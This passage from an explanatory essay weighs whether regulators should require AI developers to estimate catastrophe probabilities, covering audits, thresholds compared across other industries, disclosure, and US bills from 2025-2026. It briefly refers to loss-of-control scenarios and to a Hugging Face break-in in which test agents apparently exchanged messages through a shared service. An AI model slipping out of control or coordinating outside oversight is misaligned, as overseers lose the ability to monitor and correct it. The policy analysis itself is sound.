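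A regulator has several defences. It can set common values for anything that doesn't depend on the developer, such as the number of criminal groups, as the Treasury does for damage to buildings. Auditors can estimate the probability of each step before they see the developer's figures, and the regulator can plant errors to see whether the auditors notice, as SaferAI did with its reviewer. The regulator can also require the developer to name an assumption that would push the total over the limit if it were wrong. In this example the developer could name any step, because raising any one of them from 15% to 20% brings the total to 1.01 in 10,000.

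Scoring past estimates against actual outcomes would make repeated tuning risky. Bank supervisors do this under international rules. A bank may use its own model to calculate a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, which is two or three days in a trading year of 250. If its losses exceed that figure on five or more days in the year, supervisors can make it hold more capital, so a bank that understates its risk one year may face a higher capital requirement the next.

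AI catastrophes happen too rarely, if ever, for a regulator to test a developer's forecasts of them. But developers could also forecast smaller failures that happen often, such as how many times outside testers will get past a safeguard in the next six months. If a developer keeps underestimating these failures, the regulator should require more cautious assumptions in the developer's other estimates. The regulator would be assuming that a company honest about small failures is also honest about large ones. That may be wrong, because a company could take care only with the forecasts it knows will be scored.

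Developers would be far more tempted to tune an estimate in their favor if it could stop a release worth billions of dollars than if it only brought in extra reviewers. A regulator might therefore learn more by collecting estimates for a few years before setting a limit on the estimated risk.

### What the public sees

The Treasury publishes its full scenario and aggregate results, but keeps each insurer's answers confidential. AI would need almost the opposite approach, because a detailed scenario for a biological attack could help an attacker, so its steps would have to stay secret. The regulator would also need to know which developer gave each estimate in order to score them.

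If the formulas are secret, outsiders can't find mistakes like the severity error in the loss-of-control bowtie. One compromise is to publish the structure without the labels, for example "step 4, 15%, depends on step 2". Outsiders could then check the arithmetic and the treatment of common causes, while auditors with security clearance could judge whether 15% was reasonable.

Publication would give developers another reason to avoid numerical estimates, besides SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If a company estimated a 1% chance of a disaster, released the model anyway and then caused the disaster, plaintiffs would use the estimate against it in court. A law could prevent this use of good-faith estimates, but victims might fairly object that the company had known about the danger.

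### What a high estimate triggers

In other dangerous industries, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they stay within it. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It gives the American benchmarks for nuclear reactors as less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years and less than one large release of radiation per million reactor-years.

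A regulator could apply such a limit directly to AI and block any model whose estimated risk is too high. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer to use the limit indirectly for now, to help set capability thresholds, because risk estimates are less reliable than capability tests. Suppose the limit for an AI-assisted attack costing over $10 billion is 1 in 1,000 a year. Suppose also that experts estimate the yearly chance at 0.4 in 1,000 if a model can solve 40% of the tasks in some test, 1 in 1,000 if it can solve 60%, and 3 in 1,000 if it can solve 80%. The regulator sets the capability threshold at 60%, or somewhat lower for safety, and developers only have to run the test. If new evidence raises the estimates, the regulator lowers the threshold and keeps the limit the same. However, people may get used to the 60% threshold and forget how rough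 the estimates behind it were.

The limit also has to cover the whole industry. If 20 models each carry an independent risk of just under 1 in 1,000 a year, the combined risk is almost 2% a year. Aviation regulators faced this problem when they divided the total risk they allowed among 100 failure conditions. An AI regulator would have to do the same without knowing how many models companies will release.

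Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed limits. Operators must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 0.5% to 0.2%. It prevents an expected loss of

0.003 × $10 billion = $30 million a year

so the developer has to install it. Even if the true reduction were only 0.2 percentage points, the safeguard would pay for itself. This rule needs estimates too, but they only have to be good enough to compare the safeguard with its cost.

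No industry in the comparison by Touzet and colleagues leaves everything to probabilities.

| Sector | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand a fixed list of severe accidents under pessimistic assumptions | Estimates of core damage, radiation releases and harm outside the plant |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is |
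| Cybersecurity | Scores for how serious a software flaw is, mostly ignoring how likely an attack is | Simulated yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Banks undergo stress tests against a severe recession or market fall | Estimates of the chance of losing more than a given amount |
| US Navy submarines | Builders must supply evidence, open to verification, that the hull will stay watertight | Mainly for new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries |

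The submarine programme is the strictest, and does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should demand proof of this. They admit that nobody can currently provide such proof for a large neural network, and call for research into AI systems that could be proven safe.

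Zero risk is a hard standard for anything to meet, and Kaplan and Garrick thought that safeguards never achieve it. But a regulator can set fixed rules for the equipment around a model without understanding the model itself. For example, a rule could prohibit any shared service through which test agents can exchange messages, and an inspector could verify compliance. That rule would have mattered in the Hugging Face break-in, and applying it would not have required a probability estimate.

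### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed tests, audits and powers to block models, but the main proposals contain no numerical limit on risk. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, comes closest to requiring probabilities. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to collect data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents". Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data or model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

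A developer that did take part could release its model regardless of the test results. The bill leaves limits to a plan that the department would send to Congress within 360 days. The bill's definition of an incident would also make the likelihoods hard to use, because it covers any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", with no minimum harm. Almost any large model is close to 100% likely to do that at least once in a year of use. The department would have to separate trivial cases from dangerous ones for its figures to be very useful.

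Senator Marsha Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no action after the bill's referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. By then, Hawley was also planning a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

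Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico obtained in October and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report such a danger. The department would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

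Like SB 53, the draft as reported sets a threshold for severity but none for probability, so the judge would have to decide what probability is high enough. The developer could also pay its evaluators if they stayed independent, which is close to the arrangement Weil objects to. At the time of the report, Anthropic was still pitching the draft to lawmakers.

Two other drafts would give officials more grounds to ask for probability estimates. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) is a discussion draft from June that Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would require audits of the leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill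 that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Both drafts would override state AI laws, the House one for three years. An auditor or a court applying either draft could ask for probability estimates, because it is difficult to judge whether a company took enough care without some idea of how likely the harm was.

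### The case for a mandate

Anyone who releases a model has already acted as if serious harm were unlikely enough to accept. The case for requiring estimates assumes that writing down the probability improves that decision. Critics fear false precision, in which an official sees a figure such as "0.037%" and forgets that it rests on the judgment of a few people. The regulator can reduce this risk by accepting only ranges or bands, with a note on the evidence for each step. It can also let developers answer "no defensible estimate", as long as they then assume that the event happens and test how well their safeguards cope. That option needs a strict reviewer, because developers could otherwise use it to avoid estimating any awkward step.

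Another premise is that developers won't produce such estimates unless they have to. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds for their major decisions, and more recent reports from Anthropic and OpenAI still describe risk in words. A company that was alone in publishing a 1% estimate would look more dangerous than a rival that had published nothing. Requiring estimates from every developer removes that disadvantage. Voluntary practice might improve as methods mature, especially in Europe, but the companies with the highest risk estimates would have the least reason to publish them.

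The estimates must also be worth the experts' time. One detailed risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. If a regulator wanted nine scenarios for each of ten AI models, with five experts on each, the bill would be

9 × 10 × 5 = 450 months of part-time work

or almost 19 years of full-time work if part-time means half. The world doesn't have many people who understand both ransomware gangs and language models, and the developers employ some of them. Much of the work is reusable, though. The number of ransomware groups doesn't change with each release, and a table that converts test scores into risk can serve several models before it goes out of date. Simulated experts could fill in the routine steps, provided that people check a sample. A regulator could also start with one shared scenario a year, as the Treasury does.

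Finally, the limit has to be strict enough to protect people. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that AI companies and safety groups have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They say these groups use talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify weaker limits than society already applies to nuclear and defence systems. A legal limit written on the industry's terms could make this worse by giving official approval to risks that had only been tolerated.

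This objection concerns who sets the limit and how high, and compulsory estimates would at least show the gap between the estimated risk from AI and the risk allowed for nuclear power. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which is 6 to 8 in 10,000 a year when spread over four or five years. The American benchmark for a large radiation release allows about 1 in 10,000 a year across a fleet of 100 reactors, for an accident that would kill far fewer people. A government that believed those experts and held AI to the nuclear standard would have to stop some of what the industry is doing now. If it chose a looser standard, it would have to tell voters how much looser it was and why.
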